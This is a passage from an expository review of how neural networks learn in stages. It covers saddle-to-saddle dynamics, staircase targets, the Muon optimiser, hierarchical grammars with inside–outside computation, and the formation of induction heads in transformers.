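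Frequency can also determine what a model learns first. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer trained on a Markov chain with one common token and several rarer ones. At each step, the chain either repeats the current token or draws a new one from a fixed distribution.

When training starts from small weights, the embeddings and output weights grow first, along a single direction that depends on the token frequencies. Attention barely changes during this stage, as in single-location regression. The model then approaches a saddle point, a partial solution in which it predicts each token according to its overall frequency.

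Training gets unstuck through attention, whose weights grow exponentially and concentrate on the common token in the "focus" phase. This growth moves the embeddings of the common and rare tokens in opposite directions. The focus gradually weakens in the "dilution" phase. Small differences in frequency among the rare tokens then open up a new direction, and the cycle repeats. According to the analysis, training would get stuck if the rare tokens were all equally frequent.

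The derivation assumes unlimited data and very long inputs, and it describes training mainly near successive saddles. Chen and colleagues report that experiments on Wikipedia text and simple children's stories support the predicted cycle. If the cycle does occur in ordinary text, attention to a particular token may rise and then fall as the model improves, which would make attention harder to use as a measure of progress there.

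### When one feature makes the next learnable

Strength and frequency can't explain every order, because a network can't learn some features until it has learned others. Suppose the inputs are random bits, each equal to +1 or −1, and the target is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, whose three terms all have the same size. The network can learn to use x₁ first because x₁ is correlated with the target, while x₂ on its own is not. Once the network uses x₁, it can detect the combination x₁x₂, and then x₁x₂x₃.

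Abbe and colleagues call this the staircase property. The target x₁x₂x₃ alone, which is the parity problem, has no lower steps.

In *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (2023), Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz measure a target's difficulty by its largest "leap", the number of new inputs the network must discover at once. They conjecture that, with d inputs, learning time grows roughly as d² for a leap of one or two and as dᵏ for a larger leap k. With 100 inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, the staircase would take about 10,000 steps and x₁x₂x₃ alone about a million. They prove a version of the conjecture for certain targets and two-layer networks under a modified training procedure. Training under this procedure also moves from saddle to saddle.

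Adding easier terms to a task can therefore help a model learn a hard term faster. A stage may also come late because a prerequisite is missing, rather than because its signal is weak.

### Starting weights and optimisers

Most of these theories assume very small initial weights. When Zhang and colleagues increased the scale of the initial weights in linear attention, every plateau shortened, and at the largest scale the loss fell smoothly from the beginning. Practical transformers usually start with weights between these extremes, so we should expect their stages to be less distinct than in the theories.

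Small starting weights aren't strictly necessary for learning in stages, however. Zhang and colleagues gave a linear network large starting weights of low rank, so it began as an effectively narrow network. Its loss fell immediately and then passed through several plateaus. Small weights aren't always sufficient either. Networks with tanh units, whose response levels off for large inputs, first develop rank-one weights, as linear networks do. But these weights don't make the network behave as if it had a single unit, so it isn't guided towards the next saddle.

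The choice of optimiser may matter even more. Yüksel and colleagues found similar stages with plain stochastic gradient descent and with AdamW, a variant of Adam. But Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) argue in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that Muon, a newer optimiser, removes the preference for strong signals. Developers have used Muon to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4, so the question matters in practice.

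Muon treats the gradient of each weight matrix as a sum of patterns and gives them all roughly the same singular value, so a weak signal moves the weights about as fast as a strong one. The theory covers a simplified version called spectral gradient descent, which equalises the singular values exactly and has no momentum.

In a two-layer linear network, this can reverse the order. Each of the two weights behind a signal of strength s must reach √s, and all the weights grow at the same speed, so a signal of strength 0.25 finishes in half the time of a signal of strength 1. In linear attention, strong signals still finish first, but the gap is much smaller. A direction with variance 0.1 takes about 1.6 times as long as one with variance 0.4, compared with 16 times under gradient descent. The proof for linear attention assumes that the starting weights line up with the directions in the data.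 In both models, training doesn't pass near the saddles, so the plateaus disappear too.

Dragutinović and colleagues also tested the full version of Muon on a two-layer softmax transformer trained to continue sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers in fixed jumps. The training data included forward jumps of 1, 2 and 3, but backward jumps of only 1 and 3. The model trained with stochastic gradient descent handled the unseen backward jumps of 2 almost as well as forward ones, while the model trained with Muon did poorly on them. The researchers suggest that learning one thing at a time encouraged the model trained with stochastic gradient descent to reuse a shared rule.

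Another of their experiments shows that learning strong signals first isn't always an advantage. They trained classifiers on images of handwritten digits, each with a single added pixel whose position revealed the label, and compared each model's best accuracy on images without the pixel. Gradient descent did better than Muon when the pixel was faint, because the digit was the stronger signal. When the pixel was bright, gradient descent favoured it, and Muon did better.

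## Hidden grammar trees: one stage for each level

When the latent structure is a tree, tokens that share a parent are strongly correlated, and the correlation weakens as the nearest shared ancestor gets higher. A model can therefore detect the lowest hidden symbols first and needs more data for each level above them. For some artificial grammars, researchers can calculate how much more data each level requires.

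### Random grammars

A context-free grammar is a set of rules that each replace one hidden symbol with a short string of symbols, regardless of the symbols around it. A sentence starts as a single root symbol and is complete when only tokens remain. In a probabilistic context-free grammar, each rule also has a probability.

The random hierarchy model is a simplified family of these grammars in which every tree has the same shape. Each symbol expands into s symbols at the next level, so after L levels the sentence has s^L tokens. Each level has its own v symbols, and each hidden symbol has m equally likely rules. The researcher picks the rules at random for each grammar, but no two hidden symbols can produce the same string. Anyone who knows the rules can therefore work back from the tokens to the root.

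With s = 2 and L = 3, a sentence has eight tokens:

- The root expands into A and B.
- A expands into C and D, and B expands into E and F.
- C, D, E and F produce tokens 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8.

Suppose a model has to predict token 8. A single rule, the one for F, produced both token 8 and its sibling, token 7. Token 6 is less informative. It provides evidence about E, which provides evidence about F, which limits token 8, and this chain passes through three random choices of rule. Tokens 1 to 4 are connected to token 8 only through the root, by a chain of five choices.

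### How much data each level needs

A model has to estimate these correlations from a limited number of sentences, P, so its estimates contain random error. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, calculate when a correlation is large enough to stand out. If the lowest common ancestor of two tokens is ℓ levels up, their typical correlation is

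√[(1 − m/v^(s−1)) / (v³ m^(2ℓ−1))].

Each extra level divides this by m. The random error is about 1/(v√P), and the two are equal when

P_ℓ = v m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1)).

The numerator is the number of possible ancestors, v, multiplied by m for the ancestor's rules and by m² for each further level, because there are two branches to follow down the tree, each with m possible rules. The denominator approaches zero as the grammar gets closer to allowing every possible string, because the tokens carry no information about the tree when every string is allowed.

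The same correlations can reveal the hidden symbols. All the pairs that E can produce have the same correlation with token 8, because they are linked to it only through E. A learner can group pairs with matching correlations, treat each group as one symbol, and repeat this one level up. Using pairs instead of single tokens shrinks the correlation and the error by the same factor, so P_ℓ doesn't change.

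Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers on grammars with v = 32, m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3. Their formulas give the following thresholds for these values. The losses are upper limits, calculated from the average number of tokens that could still be the last one.

| Tokens the model can use | Candidates left | Loss in nats, at most | Training sentences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 3.47 | – |
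| Token 7 | 8.7 | 2.17 | about 340 |
| Tokens 5–7 | 3.1 | 1.13 | about 22,000 |
| Tokens 1–7 | 1.7 | 0.54 | about 1.4 million |

This grammar can produce 67 million different sentences. With a fourth level it could produce about 10^15, but the formula gives a threshold of only 90 million for that level. Using the hidden symbols is therefore far more efficient than memorising whole sentences.

The measured losses fell in steps near the predicted training set sizes, although the agreement was only qualitative. When the researchers shortened the input, the loss stopped falling at the step for the remaining tokens, so the later drops depend on the more distant tokens.

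The thresholds assume a tree of fixed shape, equally likely rules, no ambiguity, and large v and m. They also assume that a network learns as efficiently as the grouping procedure, which nobody has proved for transformers. In the closest result, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) prove that a convolutional network with L layers can learn an L-level grammar from roughly m^L labelled sentences (*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*). But their network predicts the root instead of a token, and they train its layers one at a time.

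Correlations in ordinary text have no such regular steps. In Shakespeare's plays, Cagnetta and Wyart found that the correlation between characters falls smoothly, roughly as distance to the power −1.4. Because the random error shrinks as 1/√P, doubling the distance over which correlations are detectable should take about seven times as much text. Transformers with different context lengths stopped improving at training set sizes that fitted this relation. So the useful range of context seems to grow with data in real text, but this doesn't imply separate stages.

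### The same order over training time

Cagnetta and Wyart's curves show the effect of more data, not of longer training. In a follow-up, *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) tracked individual training runs in which the model received new sentences at every step. The loss of a four-layer transformer again moved from one predicted level to the next.

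Convolutional networks learned the higher levels with much less data than transformers. Each extra level required about m times as much data for convolutional networks and about m² times as much for transformers. With m = 4, that is a factor of 4 instead of 16. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so after learning to recognise a hidden symbol in one place, it can recognise that symbol everywhere. Networks without this sharing matched them for the first two drops and then fell behind. The data needed per level therefore depends on the architecture as well as the grammar.

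Cagnetta and colleagues also tested what the transformer's final hidden vector represents. They either replaced a hidden symbol and regenerated all the tokens below it, or kept the symbol and picked a different rule for it. At each stage, the vector became sensitive to replacing a symbol one level higher. It was also sensitive to a change of rule at first, but this sensitivity largely faded, so the vector came to represent the symbol rather than the particular tokens it had produced.

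### Filtering out the upper levels

Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, used hierarchical filtering to find out which levels of the tree a model relies on. Their sentences have 16 tokens and come from a four-level binary tree with four symbols. Raising the filter setting k removes more of the tree's structure. At k = 2, the usual rules apply within each block of four tokens, but the symbols at the top of the four blocks are drawn independently given the root. At k = 3 only pairs keep their structure, and at k = 4 no group of tokens does. Filtering does not change the probability of any individual symbol given the root.

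For each setting, an exact method called belief propagation gives the best possible prediction by passing probabilities up and down a tree of known shape. The researchers could therefore compare a transformer with a series of ideal predictors, each of which accounts for larger blocks than the one before.

A four-layer transformer was trained on unfiltered sentences to fill in one missing token. During training, its predicted probabilities came close to those of each ideal predictor in turn, from the one that ignores all blocks to the one that uses the full tree. Accuracy on the filtered test sets changed in clear steps.

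In a second task, predicting the root, accuracy rose at first on all the filtered test sets. Later it fell on the heavily filtered ones while it continued to rise on the full data. This drop showed that the model had learned to use long-range correlations that the filtered sentences don't contain.

The rules in this grammar have unequal probabilities, and the correlations don't fall in visible steps as distance increases. Stages can therefore appear without stepped correlations, at least when the tree has a fixed shape. Most of the results come from one randomly drawn grammar, though the researchers saw similar behaviour in other grammars.

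The trained model's attention patterns also resembled the tree. When the training data was unfiltered, each layer combined larger blocks than the one before. Attention was nearly uniform when the data was fully filtered (k = 4). The researchers also trained small classifiers to identify a token's ancestors from its hidden vector. At layer n, the classifiers did well for ancestors up to about n levels above the token, and worse for higher ones.

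### Trees of varying shape

In all these experiments, the same positions always belong together, so the model can learn the grouping once. In real sentences, the grouping varies. In "I saw him with the binoculars", the phrase "with the binoculars" may describe the seeing or the person seen, and each reading has its own tree. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) studies learning in stages when the tree's shape varies.

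The grammar has three levels with eight symbols each. A hidden symbol expands into two or three symbols with equal probability, so sentences have 8 to 27 tokens and their trees can take 1,872 shapes. If each level has v symbols and the grammar allows a fraction f of all possible strings, each hidden symbol has fv two-way rules and fv² three-way rules. Here v = 8 and f = 1/4, so each hidden symbol has 2 two-way rules and 16 three-way rules.

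Parley trained transformers similar to GPT-2 to predict only the last token of each sentence. Some models trained on all tree shapes, others only on trees that always branch three ways. All were tested on the 27-token sentences that these three-way trees produce.

These sentences are rare in the mixed training data because all 13 expansions have to be three-way, which happens once in 8,192 sentences. With 128 new sentences per step, two million steps of training would include about 33,000 of them. The grammar can produce more than 10^16 such sentences, so the model can't succeed by memorising them.

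### The inside–outside algorithm

When the trees vary in shape, the inside–outside algorithm gives the best possible prediction. It generalises belief propagation to trees of unknown shape.

1. **Start with the tokens.** The known tokens are fixed, and the missing last token could be any of the eight, with equal weight.
2. **Work upwards (the inside pass).** For each stretch of neighbouring tokens and each hidden symbol, calculate the probability that the symbol would produce exactly that stretch. For a rule that turns Z into A and B, multiply the rule's probability by the probability that A produces the left part and the probability that B produces the right part. Then add up the results for all rules and all ways of splitting the stretch.
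3. **Work back down (the outside pass).** For each symbol and stretch, calculate how well that symbol fits the rest of the sentence. B's value comes from multiplying Z's outside value by the rule's probability and A's inside value, again added up over all the possibilities.
4. **Read off the answer.** At the last position, the outside values of the eight tokens, rescaled to add up to 1, are the predicted probabilities.

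The inside pass finds many false candidates because some strings happen to match a rule that didn't produce them. The outside pass removes candidates that can't be part of a complete tree. The algorithm also stores its result for each stretch, so it doesn't have to check all 1,872 shapes separately.

### Four stages for three levels

Guessing evenly among the eight tokens gives a loss of 2.08 nats. The first improvement comes from the two tokens before the last one. If every branching is three-way, these leave about vf = 2 candidates, so the loss should be about

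ln(vf) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

With varying trees, the last three tokens may come from one three-way rule. But the last two may instead come from a two-way rule, with the token before them belonging to another branch. Each possibility allows about two candidates, and some candidates fit both. The predicted loss is

ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2 = 0.69 + 0.75 × 0.69 ≈ 1.21 nats.

These formulas assume that vf is large, but here it is only 2. Some contexts allow more candidates than others, and accounting for this raises the two values to roughly 0.9 and 1.3. The order of the plateaus stays the same, but the gap between them narrows somewhat.

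The models trained on varying trees first levelled off near the higher value and only later reached the lower one. This adds a stage that doesn't occur with fixed trees. Parley attributes it to the model learning to recognise the three tokens before the final three as a unit. If both groups match three-way rules, the final group's match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the model can safely apply the three-way rule to it.

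The next two drops come from using the last nine tokens and then the whole sentence. The predicted losses after these drops are almost the same for fixed and varying trees, because someone who knows the rules can usually work out the tree's shape when f is this small. Cagnetta and Wyart's counting formula gives upper bounds of about 0.46 and 0.29 nats for these losses.

### Reading the hidden symbols

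To find out what the model represents at each stage, Parley trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a hidden symbol from the model's internal vectors. Parley trained each probe on 32,768 sentences and tested it on others. Each probe used the vector at the last token of the stretch that the symbol produces, because that is the first position at which the model has processed the whole stretch.

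The choice of position fits earlier work on models that had finished training. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) describes experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which attention heads gathered information at phrase boundaries.

Parley probed for three hidden symbols at four checkpoints, one for each stage.

| Training step | What the model's loss matches | Hidden symbol that becomes readable |
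|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | Last three tokens, without knowing how they group | None of the three |
| 16,384 | Last three tokens, correctly grouped | Parent of tokens 22–24 |
| 262,144 | Last nine tokens | Parent of tokens 19–21 |
| 2,097,152 | The whole sentence | Symbol that covers tokens 1–9 |

So each stage coincides with a hidden symbol that the model needs for it. But the second row has another possible explanation. Only a tree that branches three ways at every level can have 27 tokens, so a model could learn to group the last tokens in threes whenever the input is at its maximum length. The probes favour Parley's explanation but don't rule this one out. Testing the same checkpoint on shorter sentences that end in two three-way groups would help distinguish the two explanations.

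### How the work spreads across layers

Parley also trained probes to predict the last token from each layer. In a three-layer model trained on fixed trees, the probes could recover the best prediction for the first stage after layer 1, the second after layer 2 and the third after layer 3. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* cites a similar result for fixed trees, where nearly all the computation happens in the upward pass and the downward pass takes only the final layer.

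Models trained on varying trees divided the computation differently across layers. Early in training, only the first few layers improved the prediction. By the last stage, the symbol covering tokens 1–9 could be read around the middle of the network in both six-layer and twelve-layer models, and the prediction of the last token then improved gradually through the second half. Parley interprets the two halves as an inside pass followed by an outside pass.

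Depth seems to matter for learning varying trees. Three-layer models never fully reached the final loss on them, even with wider layers and about ten million training steps. Parley conjectures that four layers are the minimum. Six-layer models trained better, and going to twelve layers brought no further gain.

The probes show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. A probe could read a symbol from a vector that doesn't affect the prediction, and the prediction could improve layer by layer without anything like an outside pass. A more direct test would be to swap the vector at token 9 between two sentences and check whether the predicted last token changes as it would under the algorithm.

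There is also no formula yet for how much data each of these stages needs. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, have one for varying trees, but only for predicting the root from labelled sentences. If m₂ and m₃ are the numbers of two-way and three-way rules and p₂ is the probability of a two-way branching, the data needed grows as

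v m₃ m₂^(L−1) × (2/p₂²)^(L−1).

Experiments with convolutional networks and transformers fit this growth. The formula comes from a grouping algorithm, and the researchers conjecture that it extends to trained networks. They leave token prediction as an open question.

### When the levels arrive together

Some grammars don't produce one stage for each level. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict the last of four tokens. In their grammars, each symbol can expand into any pair, but some pairs are far more likely than others. A single setting determines whether a symbol has many likely expansions (a dense grammar) or only a few (a sparse one).

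With a dense grammar and 48 symbols, the model first learned to use the last token's sibling. It then plateaued until training had run roughly a thousand times as long, when it learned to use the other two tokens. The first stage took time proportional to V, the number of symbols, and the second took time proportional to V³.

With a sparse grammar, the loss fell in a single drop as the model learned to use all three tokens, and the time before this drop grew only as about √V. Relative to the sibling's contribution, the distant tokens lowered the loss by more than they did in the dense grammar.

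Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta can derive the exponents 1 and ½ for a simple one-level model trained with Adam, but not the exponent 3. Cagnetta and Wyart's formula suggests why the plateau might disappear. Each level needs m² times as much data as the one below, so when m is close to 1, all levels need about the same amount. However, the two families of grammar differ, so this link is only plausible.

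The training task may matter as well. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) trained small transformers to predict every token in a sentence, as language models do. They tracked the loss on separate subgrammars, the parts of a grammar generated from particular hidden symbols, and found that the models improved on all of them in parallel. Schulz and colleagues note that Cagnetta and Wyart, by contrast, used grammars without recursion and trained models to predict only the last token.

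The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Subgrammars can appear side by side in a sentence, while the stages in the random hierarchy model concern how far back from one particular token the network uses context. A network could improve on several subgrammars at once and still learn short-range dependencies before long-range ones within each. These steps might then not show up in the loss averaged over all tokens. Measuring the loss separately for each position and each ancestor level would show whether the stages still occur under ordinary next-token training.

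## Markov chains and causal graphs read from the context

In most of the grammar experiments, every sentence follows the same rules, so the model can store them in its weights. When the rules change from one sequence to the next, the model instead has to learn a procedure for working them out from the earlier tokens. The best-studied such procedure is the induction head. If the feedback explanation of sudden drops is right, the induction head should form suddenly, because its parts are in two layers and are of little use without each other.

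### How an induction head works

The circuit performs three operations. Given the sequence "the cat sat on the", it predicts "cat" as follows:

1. **Look back.** After the first-layer head, called a previous-token head, has done its copying, position 2 contains "cat, preceded by the", position 3 contains "sat, preceded by cat", and so on.
2. **Match.** The induction head in the second layer compares the current token, "the", with these stored predecessors. Only position 2 matches, so it receives nearly all the attention.
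3. **Copy.** The head reads "cat" from position 2 and raises its probability as the next token.

Without the look-back step, position 2 would contain only "cat" and its own place in the sequence, so "the" would have nothing to match. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, even if the two never occurred together in training.

### The abrupt change in language models

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning as the drop in loss from the 50th token of a text to the 500th. In models with at least two layers, this drop grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. The final value was about the same for models of very different sizes.

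Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a bump there. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

The models' errors also changed in a way consistent with induction heads. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

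But timing alone doesn't prove that induction heads caused the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to let each head blend each position's key (the vector that attention matches against) with the previous position's key. This makes a previous-token head unnecessary, so an induction head needs only one layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they had with the original architecture.

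They also switched off individual heads in small trained models. In the models without feed-forward layers, induction heads accounted for nearly all the in-context learning. This shows what the trained models use for in-context learning, but the change in architecture is better evidence about what delays this ability during training.

The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had no switch-off tests for their full-scale models and only about 15 checkpoints for each. They also raise the possibility that models learn at this point to combine information across layers in general, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time. And other mechanisms may be needed to keep the difference constant at 0.4 nats, since the loss at the 50th token keeps falling.

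### From single tokens to pairs

Random Markov chains make it easier to see what the model does before the induction head forms. Edelman and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on 100-token sequences from randomly drawn chains. Most of the chains had two or three possible tokens, and all transition tables were equally likely.

Suppose the sequence so far is A B A B A A B A, which contains five As and three Bs. The current token is A, and the four earlier As were followed by B, B, A and B. Three rules give different predictions for the next token.

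| Rule | What it counts | Probability of A | Probability of B | Loss if B comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even guess | Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Single-token frequencies | 5 As, 3 Bs | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Pair frequencies | After A: 1 A, 3 Bs | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

The pair rule adds one to each count, which gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) for B. This is the best estimate when all transition tables are equally likely beforehand. The single-token rule gives A the higher probability because A is common, even though B has usually followed A.

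An induction head can calculate the pair frequencies by attending equally to every token that followed an earlier A. Here those are the tokens at positions 2, 4, 6 and 7, and three quarters of them are B. Edelman and colleagues call a head that does this a statistical induction head.

During training, the loss dropped quickly to the level of the single-token rule, improved only slightly for a long time, and then dropped close to the best possible value. The model's predicted probabilities were closest to a uniform distribution at first, then to the single-token rule, and finally to the pair rule. Ten runs with different seeds went through the same sequence, although the timing of the second drop varied somewhat.

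A one-layer transformer did not progress beyond the single-token rule, even with eight times as much training, though one attention layer was enough for several stages on the fixed chain that Yüksel and colleagues used. When each token depended on the two before it, a model with three heads per layer learned single-token frequencies first, then pair frequencies, then triple frequencies.

### Does the partial solution cause the delay?

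Learning the single-token rule might help a model learn the pair rule, or it might hinder it. To find out, Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains in which single-token frequencies were more or less informative, then tested all the models on the original mix of chains.

Let a be the probability that A follows A, and b the probability that A follows B. If b is close to a, the current token hardly affects the next one, and single-token frequencies predict it nearly as well as possible. If b is close to 1 − a, both tokens are about equally common in the long run, so counting them is nearly useless for prediction. Models trained on this second kind of chain learned the pair rule much faster, with no long plateau.

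This suggests that the partial solution delays the full one, but the models that learned faster also had a stronger pair signal to learn from. The average difference between a and b, which determines how much the current token helps predict the next, is about 0.5 in the chains that make the single-token rule useless and only about 0.1 in those that favour it. A cleaner test would keep this difference constant while varying how common the two tokens are.

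### Why the second layer starts first

The theoretical argument for the delay, which doesn't depend on that comparison, uses a minimal model with two sets of adjustable numbers. The look-back weights control how strongly the first layer reads the current token and each token before it. The matching table controls how strongly the second layer responds when it compares the current token with a token the first layer has read.

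| Rule | Look-back weights | Matching table |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token frequencies | All on the current token | The same for every pair of tokens |
| Pair frequencies | All on the previous token | High for identical tokens, zero for others |

All look-back weights start equal, and so do all entries in the matching table. After one step of gradient descent, the entries for identical tokens have grown about four times as much as the others, so the table is already moving toward the correct solution.

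The first gradient of the look-back weights favours the current token most and falls off with distance. While the matching table is still nearly even, weights with this pattern implement the single-token rule. The weight on the previous token becomes the largest only at the second step, when the table has begun to favour identical tokens. If the matching table learns slowly, the look-back weights therefore move towards the partial solution for longer. The strong preference for the current token disappears for chains in which both tokens are equally common.

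The theory also predicts that the first layer should learn to attend more to tokens one, three or five steps back, although only one step is useful. In a two-token chain with equally common tokens, the correlation between tokens n steps apart is λⁿ, where λ is positive if tokens tend to repeat and negative if they tend to alternate. The gradient for looking back n steps depends on the average of λⁿ⁺¹ over all chains. This power is never negative when n is odd, but repeating and alternating chains cancel out when n is even. Edelman and colleagues found this bias toward odd distances in their transformers shortly before the second drop in the loss.

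However, the calculation covers only two steps of training with two possible tokens. The proof that two steps are enough also requires switching to specially chosen chains for the second step. When the researchers trained the minimal model, it spent little or no time at the single-token plateau. So the theory explains the order in which the layers learn better than it explains the length of the plateau in a transformer.

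### How the gradient finds a causal graph

In a Markov chain, each position depends on the one just before it. In the causal graphs that Nichani and colleagues use, a position can depend on any earlier position, called its parent. The trained transformer uses a generalised induction head. In the first layer, each position attends to its parent. In the second layer, the last token attends to all positions whose parent has the same value as the last token, and the average of those positions gives the prediction.

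The model never receives the graph, so it has to learn from the gradient which position is the parent. Suppose the second layer already tends slightly to match identical tokens. If position i attends a little more to position j, the last token will attend more to position i whenever the token at j equals the last token. This helps the prediction most when j is the true parent of i, because the token at i then depends on the token at j in the way that best matches how the answer depends on the last token.

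Nichani and colleagues show that the gradient for the true parent contains a quantity called the χ² mutual information, which measures how far two variables are from being independent:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y)² / (P(x)P(y)) − 1.

The sum runs over all pairs of values, and the result is averaged over the random transition tables. For example, suppose a chain has two equally common tokens, A and B, and each token repeats the previous one 90 per cent of the time. The pairs AA and BB each have probability 0.45, and AB and BA each have 0.05. If the tokens were independent, every pair would have probability 0.25. The mutual information is therefore (2 × 0.45² + 2 × 0.05²)/0.25 − 1 = 0.64.

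For this chain, the corresponding gradient term is 0.64 for the parent, 0.51 for the position two steps back and 0.41 for three steps back. The parent always has the largest value because information can't increase as it passes through further random steps (the data processing inequality). Attention to the parent therefore grows fastest and remains the largest until the parent receives nearly all of the attention. Positions without a parent have a gradient near zero, so their attention stays roughly uniform.

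The theorem guarantees that training recovers the graph and brings the loss close to its minimum for long sequences. It relies on several assumptions:

- **The graph.** Each position has at most one parent, and a fixed minimum share of positions have one. The graph must also provide enough nearly independent samples within each sequence.
- **The transition tables.** No transition is too unlikely, the current token has some effect on the next, and the distribution of tables treats all tokens alike.
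- **The model.** Only the look-back weights and the matching table can change. The matching table starts with a small preference for identical tokens.
- **The training.** Gradient descent uses the average loss over all possible data. It trains the first layer to the end before it starts on the second.

This order differs from the one in Edelman and colleagues' model, where the second layer starts learning first. Nichani and colleagues start the second layer with a weak version of the right matching table, which Edelman and colleagues' model has to learn. In both cases, the first layer can find the useful position only once the second layer can match at least weakly. Because the theorem fixes the order in advance, it can't explain why ordinary training has a plateau.

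If each position has several parents, the first layer needs a separate head for each parent. In experiments with two and three parents, each head learned a different one. Nichani and colleagues don't prove this case because the heads must first stop behaving alike. The same difficulty arises when several heads compete for the strongest signal.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

These theories suggest that the parts of the circuit delay each other's learning, but they simplify the network heavily. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested the idea in a two-layer transformer by clamping, which means they fixed the output of one part of the circuit at its ideal value from the start of training while the rest learned normally.

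Each input shows two handwritten characters with a label after each, followed by a query character that belongs to the same class as one of them. The labels are random in every sequence, so the model has to read the answer from the context. The loss first levels off at ln 2, where the model has narrowed the five possible labels to the two in the input but gives both equal probability. The loss then drops almost to zero.

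A product of three quantities behaves like the two-weight model of sudden drops. It plateaus while at least two of the quantities still have to grow. If two are fixed at their final values, the third grows smoothly from the start. Singh and colleagues looked for parts of the circuit that behaved this way.

| Clamped parts | Shape of the loss curve |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
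| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| Whole look-back step | Plateau, then a sharper drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Label copying | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| Look-back and matching | Smooth fall |
| Look-back and label copying | Nearly smooth fall |

The plateau therefore comes from the interaction of three parts (looking back, matching and copying the label), not from any one of them. Providing the right attention to the previous token made little difference on its own, although researchers often use this attention pattern to track the formation of induction heads. In the moving-window task, by contrast, fixing the attention weights and embeddings removed the plateau, but that task needs only one attention pattern.

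The copying result was surprising because most earlier work had treated copying as easy and concentrated on matching. More classes of characters made only matching slower to learn, while more labels made only copying much slower to learn. Either change delayed the drop in the full model's loss, so the loss curve alone wouldn't show which part was responsible. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might also delay induction heads in language models by making copying slower to learn.

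The full model had eight heads in its second layer, and several of them became induction heads. Switching off the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, because the others could compensate. But that head alone reached about 98 per cent accuracy. The common test of removing one head at a time can therefore make an important head look unimportant. Models with only one second-layer head also learned the task, but more slowly. The clamping results come from this one-head version.

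### Two timescales

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, calculate how long the circuit should take to form as the context grows. In their task, the context contains N pairs of items and labels, followed by one of the items as the query. They prove that, in a simplified two-layer transformer whose weights start at zero, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways. Only three of these end up large, and together they form an induction head. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the head formed slightly sooner, so the other 16 don't help it form.

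Gautam Reddy had already proposed a model of the induction head with three corresponding parameters in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (2024). According to Muşat and colleagues, Reddy's model sets the attention scores directly. They instead derive the three parameters from the training of a transformer's weights.

| Parameter | What it does | Time to reach half strength |
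|---|---|---|
| Output weight | Uses the label that attention retrieves as the answer | Proportional to N |
| Matching weight | Makes the query attend to the label of the same item | Proportional to N² |
| Look-back weight | Makes each label attend to its own item | Proportional to N², after the matching weight |

As in single-location regression, the output weight can learn first because the output of untrained attention already contains a small share of the right label. That share is about 1/N, so the time needed grows in proportion to N.

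The signal for learning to match is only about 1/N² for N pairs, because the second layer still spreads its attention over the whole context and the first layer has only weakly copied each item into the position of its label. Once matching works, the look-back weight has a strong gradient and grows quickly. Doubling the number of pairs doubles the time needed to learn the output weight but makes the whole process take about four times as long.

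This agrees with Zucchet and colleagues' measurements for associative recall, where the time grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25. In their toy model with a single attention pattern, the plateau grew only about linearly with sequence length. Plausibly, each untrained attention layer multiplies the plateau's length by N.

The early growth of the output weight also resembles the partial solutions in the other two tasks. In each case, the model first learns to use the context, before it learns to pick out the relevant part. This gives the single-token rule for Markov chains and an even guess between the two labels for handwritten characters.

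The proof of the two timescales makes strong assumptions. All items, labels and position vectors have the same length and are at right angles to one another. The query always repeats the last item, and only the three parameters can change. All labels also share a single output weight, so learning to copy one label means learning to copy them all. The theory therefore can't reproduce Singh and colleagues' finding that more labels slow copying down. *Phase Transitions in Attention* points out that the two timescales alone can't establish a phase transition, since a gradual change could have them too.

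### Formation times in language models

Recent measurements show that the window Olsson and colleagues found does not hold for every model. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares three language models that each use about a billion weights per token. In the two trained on DCLM, a dataset of web text, the induction circuit reached its final size after 20 to 23 billion tokens. In the third, trained on the Pile, a mixed collection, this took about 6 billion. The models also differ in architecture, so the data may not account for the whole difference.

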